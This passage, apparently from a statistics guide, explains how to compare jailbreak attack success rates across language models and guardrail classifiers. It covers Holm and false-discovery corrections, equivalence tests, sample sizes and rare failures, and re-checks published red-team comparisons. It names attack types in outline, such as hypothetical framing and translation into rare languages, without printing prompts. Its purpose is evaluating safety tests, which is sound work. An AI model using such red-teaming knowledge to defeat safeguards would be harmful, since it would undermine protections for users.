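The looser thresholds don't weaken the guarantee. Suppose k of the m rivals are truly no different from A. The chance that any of their p-values is at or below 0.05/k is at most 5%. If all of them are above 0.05/k, the procedure stops at the first one it reaches without declaring any of them different, because at least k tests remain and the threshold is therefore at most 0.05/k. Holm gives an example of ten tests in which four effects are very large, two are moderate and four are zero. Bonferroni detects both moderate effects 44% of the time, and Holm's procedure does so 57% of the time.

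Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, call Holm's method "uniformly better" than Bonferroni. They present it as adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. Each adjusted value is the original p-value times the number of tests remaining, but never less than the previous adjusted value. For F, 2 × 0.045 is 0.090, which is less than E's adjusted value of 0.093, so F's adjusted value is also 0.093.

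This rule can produce odd-looking ties. Chandrahas applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs of nine models on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. An uncorrected z-test on the same scores would give each a p-value below 0.05. The tests were unpaired because only total scores were public, and a paired analysis might well find more of these gaps significant.

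Holm's procedure can't shorten confidence intervals. To give 95% confidence that all 21 intervals for the pairwise differences between seven models are correct, the Bonferroni method extends each interval 3.04 standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of 1.96, which makes it 55% wider.

### False-discovery control

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed the looser goal of limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant (counted as zero if no results are declared significant). The procedure compares the i-th smallest of m p-values with a threshold of 0.05 × i/m. It then declares significant the largest p-value that meets its threshold, along with all smaller ones. In the table, G and F miss their thresholds but E meets its threshold, so B, C, D and E are significant.

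Their proof assumes independent tests, which comparisons that all involve model A are not. Later work extended the method to some kinds of dependence.

Benjamini and Hochberg recommend familywise control when one false alarm is likely to make the overall conclusion wrong, as when someone picks a single treatment from those that beat the standard one. Choosing a model to deploy is similar. They recommend their own method for screening, where a few false leads are tolerable. An evaluator might use it to find which of 50 kinds of request to investigate further.

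The number of tests to correct for depends on the claim:

| Claim | Tests | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| A is more robust than one rival, named before the test | 1 | None |
| A, named before the test, is more robust than all six rivals | 6, all of which must be significant | None |
| A is more robust than these particular rivals out of six | 6 | Holm |
| Any pair in a table of seven models may differ | 21 | Holm |
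| These results deserve a follow-up | All those screened | False-discovery control |

The second claim needs no correction because it is wrong only if at least one rival is as robust as A, and the test against that rival already has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the developer chose the rival in the first row after seeing the results, the claim belongs in the third row.

### Ten guardrail models

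*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) used a Bonferroni correction to compare ten guardrail models, which are classifiers that screen prompts before a chatbot answers them. Each model classified the same 1,445 prompts, 935 harmful and 510 harmless. Ten models make 45 pairs, so the threshold for McNemar's test was 0.05/45, or 0.0011. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy, 85.3%, and all nine comparisons with it had p-values below 0.001.

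The runner-up scored 82.8%, about 36 prompts behind the top model. With that gap, McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.001 only if at most about 130 prompts are discordant, meaning that one model was right and the other wrong. The runner-up would then have to be wrong on roughly three-quarters or more of the 212 prompts that the top model got wrong. This is possible, but Young doesn't report the discordant counts, so readers can't check it.

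Accuracy also differs from ASR because it rises when a model lets harmless prompts through. ShieldGemma-2B was more accurate than LlamaGuard-3-1B (62.4% against 59.9%) but missed more of the harmful prompts (55% against 42%). Correcting for 45 tests also can't make up for an unrepresentative set of prompts. On 145 prompts written for the study, Qwen3Guard's accuracy was only 33.8%, and at least four other models did better.

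### Why the lowest observed rate is probably too low

The model with the lowest observed ASR usually ranks lowest partly because it is robust and partly because of luck, which won't carry over to another test. Suppose seven models all have a true ASR of 20% and each faces its own sample of 200 requests. Each observed rate then has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, and on average the lowest of the seven will be 16.2% and the highest 23.8%, although the models are equally robust. If all seven face the same requests and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the lowest rate will average 17.3%, because an easy or hard set of requests moves all the rates together. When the models' true rates differ, the lowest observed rate is still biased downward, but by less.

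Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, point out that large estimates often result from large standard errors. If a table mixes models tested on 50 requests with others tested on 500, the models tested on 50 will tend to be overrepresented at the top and bottom of the ranking.

The simplest remedy is to test the apparent winner again on new requests and report that result. Repeating the attacks on the old requests corrects only for chance variation between runs, so the winner's lead may still be due to which requests were sampled.

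### A range of ranks

Significance tests can also give each model a range of possible ranks, where rank 1 is the lowest ASR among M models. If s models are significantly more robust than a given model and t are significantly less robust, its rank is between s + 1 and M − t. In the invented example, no model is significantly more robust than A and three are significantly less robust after Holm's correction, so A's rank is between 1 and 4. This range is valid for one model chosen in advance. For all seven ranges to be correct together, the correction has to cover all 21 pairs.

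The R package *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) accounts for the correlations between the estimates instead of applying Holm's correction. It simulates how large the largest standardized difference would be by chance and uses the 95th percentile of the simulated values as the cutoff for every pair. For seven independent and equally precise estimates, the cutoff is 2.95 standard errors, slightly below Bonferroni's 3.04. The package can also list all the models that might be the best. It relies on a normal approximation, so it is unsuitable when several models have no successful attacks.

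A bootstrap is easier to program. It resamples requests, keeps all the models' outcomes on each request together, ranks the models in every resample and takes the middle 95% of each model's ranks. But it is unreliable when models are tied. If two models are truly tied for first, each one's range should include both first and second place, and a bootstrap range often leaves one out. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini simulated tables of 10 and 30 models. The bootstrap ranges contained the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% of the time with them. Ranges from Holm-corrected tests contained them at least 98% of the time in both cases. Several well-defended models may be almost tied, so the test-based ranges are safer for ASRs.

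The width of the ranges also depends on what counts as an independent observation. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) ranked 15 models using 57 school and professional subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When all 570,000 results per model were treated as separate observations, the models were clearly distinguishable. When the 57 subjects were treated as a sample from a larger population, the ranges overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth. Anyone comparing ASRs faces the same choice with harm categories, but there are usually only seven or ten of them.

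### Estimating all the models together

A hierarchical model can treat target models in the same way as harm categories. For target model j and request i,

log-odds(p_ij) = μ + u_j + v_i, with u_j ~ Normal(0, τ²)

Here u_j measures how vulnerable the target model is, v_i how easily the request succeeds, and τ how much the target models differ. Bonferroni and Holm leave the estimated rates where they are and demand stronger evidence. A hierarchical model instead pulls the estimates towards their average, and pulls the noisiest ones most. On the scale of the rates, this is approximately

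adjusted rate = w × observed rate + (1 − w) × average rate, with w = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

Suppose the average ASR is 20%, and the lowest is 14% with a standard error of 2.8 points. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the weight w on the model's own rate is 0.53 and its adjusted rate is 16.8%. If the standard deviation is 10 points, w is 0.93 and the adjusted rate is 14.4%. Adjusting toward the average counteracts the bias from picking out the model with the lowest observed rate.

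The AI Security Institute's HiBayES software fits statistical models of this kind, and the paper by Luettgau and colleagues works through examples with code-writing, reasoning and agent tasks. One example uses a beta-binomial model because most tasks either always succeeded or always failed. Repeated attacks on the same requests may show the same pattern.

Anyone adapting the examples should check the priors. One example, which compares two models on thousands of questions, uses a prior for τ with a scale of only 0.1 in log-odds, or about 1.6 percentage points at an ASR of 20%. With 200 requests per model, a τ of 0.1 would shrink each model's observed distance from the average by about three-quarters. Another example uses a scale of 0.5, and a τ of that size would shrink the distance by only about a tenth.

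Gelman and colleagues argue that a hierarchical model usually makes corrections for multiple tests unnecessary, and Luettgau and colleagues agree. *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?* (2019) tested this on 201,600 simulated datasets. Pulling estimates weakly or moderately towards the average did not always keep the familywise error rate at its target, and even slightly unequal amounts of data per group could push it above the target. Evaluators who need a guaranteed familywise error rate should therefore use Holm's procedure. It is also doubtful that the target models' attack success rates share a common distribution if one model has a much stronger defense than the rest, and the hierarchical model will then pull that model's estimated rate up towards the others.

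### When models are equally robust

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two models are equally robust. As Holm notes, a test limits the risk of a false alarm but not the risk of missing a real difference. Correcting for 21 pairs makes real differences even easier to miss.

Showing that two models are about equally robust requires an equivalence test. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference in attack success rate that would not matter in practice. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level. One tests whether the difference is below the margin, and the other whether it is above the negative of the margin. Both are significant exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between those two limits.

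With a margin of 5 points, suppose an attack succeeds on 20 of 200 requests against one model and on 18 of the same 200 against another (invented data):

| Requests that break only one model | Difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 6 | 1 point | 1.9 points | −2.1 to 4.1 points | Equivalent within 5 points |
| 20 and 18 | 1 point | 3.1 points | −4.1 to 6.1 points | Undecided |

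Neither difference is significant in McNemar's test, but only the data in the first row support a claim of equivalence.

Neuhof and Benjamini test whether one model's lead exceeds a margin of 2 percentage points. A nonsignificant result doesn't show that the models are equivalent, for the same reason that a nonsignificant result in an ordinary test of difference doesn't show that they are equal.

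Luettgau and colleagues call two models equivalent if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one, without setting a margin for the difference. A small sample for one model makes this more likely because it widens that model's interval. With 4 successes in 20 attempts against one model and 60 in 500 against another, the Wilson intervals are 8 to 42% and 9 to 15%. The models would count as equivalent under this rule, although the first could have an ASR of 40%. A better Bayesian check is the posterior probability that the difference lies within a stated margin.

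If no attack succeeds against either model, the normal interval for the difference has zero width, so the models would count as equivalent within any margin. Newcombe's 90% interval for the same result on 100 shared requests runs from −2.6 to 2.6 points, which shows equivalence within 3 points but not within 2. Well-defended models also need a smaller margin, because ASRs of 1% and 5% fall within a 5-point margin even though one is five times the other.

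## How many requests a comparison needs

Before running a test, evaluators can calculate how large a difference it is likely to detect. A test's power is its probability of detecting a true difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

### Separate samples

A gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed gap would fall short half the time, so the power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The total is 2.80 standard errors. Inserting the standard error of a difference and solving for n, the number of requests per model, gives

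n = 2.80² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

Separating ASRs of 10% and 15% requires n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275)/0.05², or about 680 requests per model. The gap is squared in the denominator, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many requests.

The same formula gives the smallest difference that a test of a given size detects 80% of the time, in percentage points:

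| Requests | Separate samples, rates near 20% | Separate samples, rates near 50% | Shared requests, 15% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.8 | 19.8 | 10.7 |
| 200 | 11.2 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| 313 | 9.0 | 11.2 | 6.1 |
| 400 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 5.4 |
| 520 | 6.9 | 8.7 | 4.7 |

### Shared requests

For a paired comparison, the number of requests depends on the gap Δ and on D, the share of requests that are discordant:

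n = [1.96√D + 0.84√(D − Δ²)]² / Δ²

Detecting a 5-point gap when 15% of requests are discordant takes about 470 requests. A medical protocol, *Diagnostic and therapeutic yield of a patient-controlled portable EEG device*, gives a sample size of 468 patients for the same two inputs. These numbers apply to the normal approximation and the mid-p version of McNemar's test. Fagerland and colleagues found that the exact version has considerably less power. It would need roughly 40 more requests here.

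If the true ASRs are 20% and 14%, as in the earlier invented example, separate samples need about 610 requests per model. Testing both models on the same requests reduces that to 520 if the models' outcomes differ on 24% of them and to 260 if they differ on 12%.

The two rates limit D. It can't be smaller than the gap between them, and *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives an upper limit of p_A + p_B − 2p_A p_B, which is the value of D if the two outcomes are independent. For rates of 10% and 15%, these limits put D between 5% and 22%, and n between about 155 and 690. If attacks tend to succeed on different requests for the two models, D can exceed that upper limit and reach 25%, which would require about 780 requests.

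A pilot can narrow this range. Suppose 15 of 100 requests in a hypothetical pilot are discordant. The Wilson interval for D runs from 9% to 23%, so the main test needs between 290 and 730 requests. A cautious evaluator plans for 730, or starts with 470 and checks D partway through. That check should count the discordant requests without looking at which model they favor, because stopping when the gap looks good raises the false alarm rate.

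Earlier evaluations may make a pilot unnecessary. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) measured how often pairs of models agreed on the validation and test questions of a reading benchmark, and found a correlation of 0.99 between the two agreement rates. For an ASR comparison, stored outcomes from similar models on the same request set could replace a pilot if the attack and judge are the same.

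It is safer to choose the smallest gap that would matter in practice and take only D from a small pilot. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* used a 30-case pilot to plan a comparison of diagnoses by four models. Of the 11 discordant cases, 7 favored one model and 4 the other, a gap of 10 points, but the plan assumed 18 points and arrived at 156 cases. With 10 points and the same corrected threshold, the formula gives about 440 cases.

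### Repeats, corrections and judge errors

With several responses per request, Miller's formula separates the two sources of variance:

n = 2.80² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / Δ²

Here ω² is the variance, across requests, of the difference between the two models' chances of breaking, σ² is a model's response noise, and K is the number of responses per request. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

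In the earlier invented example, each model's chances follow a Beta(0.2, 0.8) distribution and the correlation between the models is 0.5, so all three variances are 0.08. Detecting a 5-point gap then takes about 750 requests with one response per request from each model, 350 with five responses, and 250 with unlimited responses. Collecting five responses per request instead of one roughly halves the number of requests but more than doubles the number of responses per model, from about 750 to 1,760.

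Correcting the significance threshold for multiple comparisons replaces 1.96 with a larger z-value. It is 2.64 for six comparisons and 3.04 for 21, which raises n by about 54% and 92%, respectively, so n grows slowly with the number of tests. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as survey respondents, calculated the smallest effect detectable with 100 observations. Correcting for all pairs of 37 models raised it from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations, so detecting the same effect would take about three times as many observations.

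Judge errors can increase n by more than that. If a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and flags 10% of harmless ones, true rates of 10% and 15% become expected measured rates of 18% and 22%. The gap shrinks and the variance grows, so n rises from 680 to about 1,570.

If a judge is stricter with one model than with another, adding requests does not remove the resulting error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this effect with 350,000 ratings of answer quality by nine judge models, on a scale from 0 to 5. With a single judge and unlimited questions, the smallest detectable difference would be 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the benchmark, more than the median improvement of 0.28 points in 60 published comparisons. The paper defines the smallest detectable difference as 1.96 standard errors instead of 2.80, so a true difference of that size would be significant only half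 the time. The effect was smaller with the six current judge models, and it nearly disappeared when judges compared two answers side by side.

### New sources or more requests from old ones

Clustered requests require multiplying n by the design effect, which depends on the correlation ρ between the differences within a cluster. This is enough only if the extra requests come in new clusters, because each cluster counts for at most 1/ρ independent requests. A comparison that needs 470 independent requests therefore needs more than 47 clusters if ρ is 0.1. If ρ is 0.02, ten clusters count for at most 500 independent requests, and reaching 470 would take about 7,700 actual requests.

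Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well earlier results predict this effect. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematics problems built from templates, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates. A pilot on 15 other source questions predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 3.49, and the median measured factor on held-out questions was 3.52. The textbook design effect predicted only 2.77, because it ignores that the 100 templates were a large share of those available, which made the 100-template score vary less.

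By contrast, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks from 12 software repositories, estimates from 40 tasks in two repositories had only 1.25 times the standard deviation of estimates from 40 random tasks. They were therefore about as precise as estimates from 26 random tasks. Results from ten earlier systems predicted this ratio well, and results from three predicted it nearly as well.

The difference comes from ρ, which was about 0.74 for templates and 0.04 for repositories. By the textbook formula, increasing the problems per source from five to ten lowers the standard error by 2% for the templates and 24% for the repositories. Doubling the number of sources lowers it by 29% in both cases. Adding paraphrases of existing harmful requests therefore barely improves precision if their outcomes agree as strongly as those templates' did, but adding requests to a category whose requests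 are only loosely related can help almost as much as adding a new category. As a rough guide, variation between sources contributes more to the standard error than variation within them once each source has more than (1 − ρ)/ρ requests, which is nine if ρ is 0.1.

Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources, kept separate from those in the main test. With only six, predictions for single pilots were off by −38% to +20%. The GSM-Symbolic pilot used 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 of the evaluation it was meant to plan, so it is worth running only if several evaluations reuse it. Qiu tested the method on single models' scores, but comparing ASRs requires the ρ of the differences. For success within 16 attempts, the adjusted 95% intervals also contained the true score only 76% to 85% of the time on the more concentrated designs.

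### What small tests do to reported results

A test with low power misses most true differences, and the ones it does find look too large. Suppose again that the true ASRs are 10% and 15%. With 100 requests per model, the standard error is 4.7 points, so only an observed gap of at least 9.1 points is significant. Every significant result then overstates the true gap by at least 80%. The normal approximation gives:

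| Requests per model | Chance of a significant result | Average size of a significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12% | 16.1 points |
| 100 | 19% | 11.7 |
| 200 | 33% | 8.6 |
| 400 | 57% | 6.6 |
| 680 | 80% | 5.6 |

With 50 requests, about 3% of the significant results would favor the wrong model. If papers report mostly significant differences, the published differences will be too large on average, even when every calculation is correct.

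Paired comparisons can still have too little power. In an example from Card and colleagues, two models differ by 2 points on 500 shared items and disagree on 10% of them. The power is about 25%, and significant results exaggerate the gap by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 items, the power is nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1. Card and colleagues also surveyed papers that claimed a new best result on standard language benchmarks. On SST-2, which has 1,821 test sentences, the average claimed improvement was 0.57 points, while the smallest reliably detectable improvement was 1.02 points.

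Card and colleagues advise against calculating power from the observed gap after a test, because this only restates the p-value. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always has an "observed power" of about 50%.

### Rare failures

As ASRs approach zero, the gaps between models shrink too, and evaluators often want to know whether a new model has halved the old rate. For separate samples, that takes about 47/p requests per model, where p is the old rate:

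| Old rate | New rate | Requests per model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

The rule slightly overstates n when p is high. For the fourth row, Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* estimates by simulation that a one-sided test has 22.6% power with AdvBench's 520 requests and 18.7% with 400 from HarmBench. Pairing reduces the number of requests needed, but the comparison would still take about 1,600 even if attacks succeeded against the new model only on requests where they also succeeded against the old one.

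*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) tested 43 attacks on an agent built on GPT-5.6. Only one attack succeeded without a defense, so no defense could show a significant improvement, as the paper's power analysis had predicted. The paper concludes that choosing a best defense from these data would only reflect noise. By Fisher's test, a defense that blocked every attack would be significantly better than no defense only if at least six of the 43 attacks had succeeded without it.

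In the hand-labeled data from Wan and colleagues, the two Llama models had ASRs of 4.2% and 5.0% on 520 requests. A new test would need more than 10,000 requests per model to detect a true gap of that size.

Developers' internal test sets can be much larger than public ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports harmless responses to 99.53% (± 0.08) of harmful prompts on its consumer site, compared with 99.54% (± 0.07) for Fable 5. These were ordinary prompts without an attack. If the margins are 95% limits, they correspond to about 28,000 independent responses for Fable 5.1. Even with that many responses, the smallest difference the comparison could reliably detect would be about 0.15 percentage points, a third of the failure rate.

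Specialized sampling can estimate the probability of a rare failure with less compute. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shift sampling toward partly written responses that seem more likely to end in the failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) reports that an earlier method, which alters the model's internal activations, needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples for harmful outputs with a probability near 1 in 10,000. These methods reduce the uncertainty from sampling responses, but not the uncertainty from the choice of requests.

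### What a clean result proves

A test with no successes gives an upper limit for the rate, but Kaur asks how far it should change someone's mind. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 1% or half that. The chance that n independent requests all fail is 0.99ⁿ in the first case and 0.995ⁿ in the second, so a clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

(0.99/0.995)ⁿ

Observing no successful attacks in 458 requests multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.1, which lowers its probability from 50% to 9%. If the two candidate rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, observing no successes in 520 requests multiplies the odds by only 0.77, which lowers the probability from 50% to 43%. Reducing those odds tenfold would take 4,602 requests with no successes.

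The calculation assumes independent requests. If the 458 requests came from ten equal clusters with ρ = 0.1, a beta-binomial model gives a shift of about 2.3 times instead of ten. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company that may benefit from the paper's conclusion that skilled attack campaigns can be far more informative than fixed benchmarks. However, the arithmetic is easy to check.

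The same formula applies to a result in Anthropic's system card. The security firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 and got no useful information for any of 100 harmful queries. If the queries were independent, this result would multiply the odds of a 5% success rate over a 10% rate by more than 200, but the odds of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate by only 1.7.

### When requests are scarce

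New, independent requests are the best remedy if the rates are well above zero, but the public supply is limited. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) pooled the 200 standard HarmBench requests with AdvBench, StrongREJECT and 30 handwritten requests. Removing near-duplicates and a few other items left 875 requests. If these are independent, they are enough to distinguish a 10% attack success rate from a 15% one, but not 1% from 2%.

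Harder requests or a stronger attack help more when nearly every attack fails. If a stronger attack raises two models' rates from 1% and 2% to 10% and 20%, the comparison needs 200 requests per model instead of 2,300. But the stronger attack has to preserve the difference between the models. Kaur gives the example of a whole attack campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign shifts the odds ninefold toward the model being acceptable, but it wouldn't shift them if the campaign succeeded 90% of the time against both.

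Evaluators can also select requests that separate models well. When Anand did this for quality benchmarks, differences between systems accounted for 16.6% of the variance in scores, compared with 4 to 5% on two unselected sets and 19.2% on a third. Evaluators should select the requests using models outside the comparison, because otherwise they will favor requests on which the compared models happened to differ. The comparison's result applies only to requests of the selected kind, where gaps are probably larger than elsewhere.

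Graded scores are a less reliable remedy. They have a smaller variance than 0s and 1s with the same mean, but they may also shrink the gap between the models. If every successful response scored 0.5 instead of 1, the gap and its standard error would both halve, and the power would stay the same. Grades help if one model's harmful responses are consistently more detailed than the other's, but not when nearly all responses are refusals that score zero.

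The remaining option is to make a weaker claim, which requires no extra data. With 200 requests and five responses to each, the invented Beta models need a gap of about 6.6 points for a claim about requests in general, but only 3.5 points for a claim about those 200 requests. The weaker claim is often enough to check whether a new release is worse than the last one on a fixed list. If the data cannot support even that claim, the paper can report the interval for the difference and the smallest gap the test could reliably have detected, without ranking the models.

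## Whether published claims survive testing

The most sensitive tests need each model's outcome on each request, which papers rarely publish. Maple and colleagues note that even papers with results for several variants of an attack typically don't report which prompts the variants have in common. Still, two success rates and the number of requests are enough to run an unpaired test and to find the lowest and highest p-values a paired test could give.

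### A procedure for checking a table

1. Recover the counts by multiplying each rate by the number of requests. If the result isn't close to a whole number, the rate may be an average over runs, or some requests may be missing. With more than 100 requests, a rate rounded to a whole percentage fits several counts, so try them all. Look for technical failures too. *PACE* (2026), which presents a defense for agents that use tools, reports these separately and removes a result from its main table if they exceed 5%.
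2. Confirm that both models faced the same requests, with the same number of attempts and the same judge. If one rate counts the best of 392 responses and the other a single response, stop here, because no test on the counts can repair the comparison. A change of judge can do as much damage. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into less common languages and counted 144 successes in 150 cases by searching for refusal phrases, but 4 in 150 with a language model judge. In a sample of 50 responses from one model, 31 had simply translated the request back into English.
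3. Run the unpaired z-test, or Fisher's exact test if there are only a few successes.
4. Find the range of possible paired p-values, as described below.
5. Check how much clustering the result can withstand. Dividing its z-score by 1.96 and squaring gives the largest design effect at which it stays significant at the 5% level.
6. Correct for all the pairs that the paper could have singled out, not only those it mentions.

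### The range of paired p-values

Suppose an attack breaks model A on k_A of n requests and model B on k_B, with k_A the larger number. If c requests break only B, then

b = c + k_A − k_B

requests break only A. The overlap between the two models' failures determines c, which can be anything from 0 to the smaller of k_B and n − k_A. McNemar's exact p-value never falls as c rises, so calculating it at the two ends gives the full range.

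In the earlier invented example, the attack broke A on 40 of 200 requests and B on 28. The p-value is 0.0005 if all 28 also broke A (c = 0) and 0.18 if none did (c = 28). The overlap therefore determines whether this difference is significant at the 0.05 level. It would not if both p-values were on the same side of 0.05. The higher p-value is usually pessimistic, because it occurs only when the two models fail on as few of the same requests as the totals allow.

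Two cases need almost no calculation. A lead of five requests or fewer can't be significant at the 5% level in the exact test, whatever the overlap (four or fewer with the mid-p version). And if no request succeeds against one of the models, the overlap must be zero. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests with no attack, their language model judge counted 12 successes against Vicuna and none against Llama 2. All 12 discordant requests therefore succeeded against Vicuna, so the exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)¹², or 0.0005. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim statistical significance for any of their results and advise treating such differences as descriptive, but this difference would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 81 comparisons between models in their main table (nine sets of prompts, three judges and three pairs of models).

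### o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In a 2024 paper, OpenAI researchers reported that the company's o1 model complied less often with harmful requests than existing models did and also refused fewer harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues checked whether the paper's results on two public datasets, StrongREJECT and XSTest, supported this claim, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for comparison. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless prompts, some of which sound dangerous, such as a question about how to stab a balloon. The results appeared in a chart, so Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts by counting pixels.

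They ran unpaired z-tests. The ranges for McNemar's test follow from the same counts:

| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Unpaired p | Exact McNemar p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, automated judge | 274 of 313 safe | 247 of 313 safe | 0.004 | Under 0.0001 to 0.011 | Under 0.0001 to 0.008 |
| StrongREJECT, human labels | 92% safe | 90% safe | 0.38 | 0.03 to 0.50 | 0.02 to 0.43 |
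| XSTest | 232 of 250 answered | 222 of 250 answered | 0.12 | 0.002 to 0.18 | 0.001 to 0.14 |

With the automated judge, o1's lead on StrongREJECT is significant under any overlap. The pixel counts may be slightly off, but an error of two prompts in each would not change this.

The lead is less secure as a claim about harmful requests in general. Its z-score of 2.90 remains significant only up to a design effect of 2.2. StrongREJECT has six categories with about 52 requests each, so a correlation of only 0.023 between the differences within a category would reach that limit. The real limit is lower because there are so few clusters. This problem doesn't arise if the claim is only about these six categories.

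The human labels weaken the claimed difference more. They raised Claude's safe rate by 11.1 percentage points and o1's by 4.5, so the automated judge had been harsher on Claude. The gap shrank from 8.6 points to 2, with an unpaired 95% interval from about −2.5 to 6.5 points. The counts closest to the published percentages are 288 safe responses for o1 and 282 for Claude, which give an exact p-value below 0.05 only if Claude also failed on all 25 prompts where o1 failed. Because the percentages are rounded, the true gap could be anywhere from four to eight prompts, and a gap of four would not be significant however much the models' failures overlapped.

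On XSTest, the difference is significant under the exact test if Claude also refused at least 13 of the 18 harmless prompts that o1 refused. That is possible, since most models probably misclassify some of the same prompts as dangerous, but it can't be checked from the chart. If each model were tested on a separate sample of prompts, detecting a true gap of this size would take about 820 prompts per model.

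The original claim was that o1 did better on both measures. Supporting it requires both differences to be significant, so no correction for running two tests is needed. Beyer and colleagues conclude that the public datasets alone don't support the claim. They also state that the paper's overall findings remain sound, because OpenAI ran further evaluations on larger internal datasets. Outside researchers can't repeat those evaluations, which is one reason Beyer and colleagues want larger public datasets.

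### Seven models and 21 pairs

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* gives enough detail for a fuller check. It tested seven open models on the same 250 prompts, with 50 for each of five types of attack and one response per prompt. The main judge counted these successes:

| Model | Successes of 250 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 155 | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77 | 30.8% |
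| Qwen2.5-7B | 73 | 29.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 65 | 26.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 50 | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 18.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43 | 17.2% |

Unpaired tests on these counts reproduce the 14 significant pairs that the study reported without correction. Other methods give different numbers:

| Method | Significant pairs |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, no correction | 14 |
| Unpaired, false-discovery control | 13 |
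| Unpaired, Bonferroni or Holm | 9 |
| Exact McNemar with Holm, over all possible overlaps | 7 to 17 |

Six of the nine pairs that survive the unpaired correction involve Mistral-7B, and these six also survive under any overlap. The other three are Llama-3.2 against each of the other two Llama models, and Qwen2.5 against Llama-3. The upper limit of 17 is higher than the study's 14 because the study did not account for the pairing.

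The study doesn't state whether the 50 prompts for each type of attack are versions of the same 50 harmful requests. If they are, each request forms a cluster of five outcomes. With a correlation of 0.3 between the differences in a cluster, the design effect is 2.2, and only the six Mistral pairs remain significant. Even if all five outcomes for a request always agreed, leaving 50 independent observations per model, the p-values for those six pairs would still be below the Bonferroni threshold under the normal approximation.

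The three other surviving gaps depend mostly on one type of attack, which presents the request as hypothetical. Llama-3.2 had 31 more successes than Llama-3.1, and 28 of them came from the 50 prompts of that type. For the other two pairs, the figures are 32 out of 34 and 24 out of 30. These models may differ in how they handle hypothetical requests without differing much in general. Mistral had the highest rate for all five types of attack. But if the types are treated as a sample from a wider range of attacks, there are only five clusters, which is too few for any difference to be significant under the wild cluster bootstrap.

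### When the judge decides

One significant difference in the same study clearly came from the judge. The study's secondary judge was a simple program that marked a response as a success unless it was very short or contained a phrase from a list of refusals. It counted 42 successful attacks against Llama-3 and 102 against Llama-3.1. An unpaired test gives a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁹, which would remain significant after any reasonable correction for multiple tests. The main judge counted 43 and 46 successes (p = 0.73).

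The program recognized refusals only if they used straight apostrophes, so it counted at least 49 refusals with curly apostrophes among the 102 successes against Llama-3.1. Removing them leaves 53 successes compared with 42, with a p-value of 0.21. The original 24-point gap was largely due to this error, which checking only the sample size and p-value would not have revealed.

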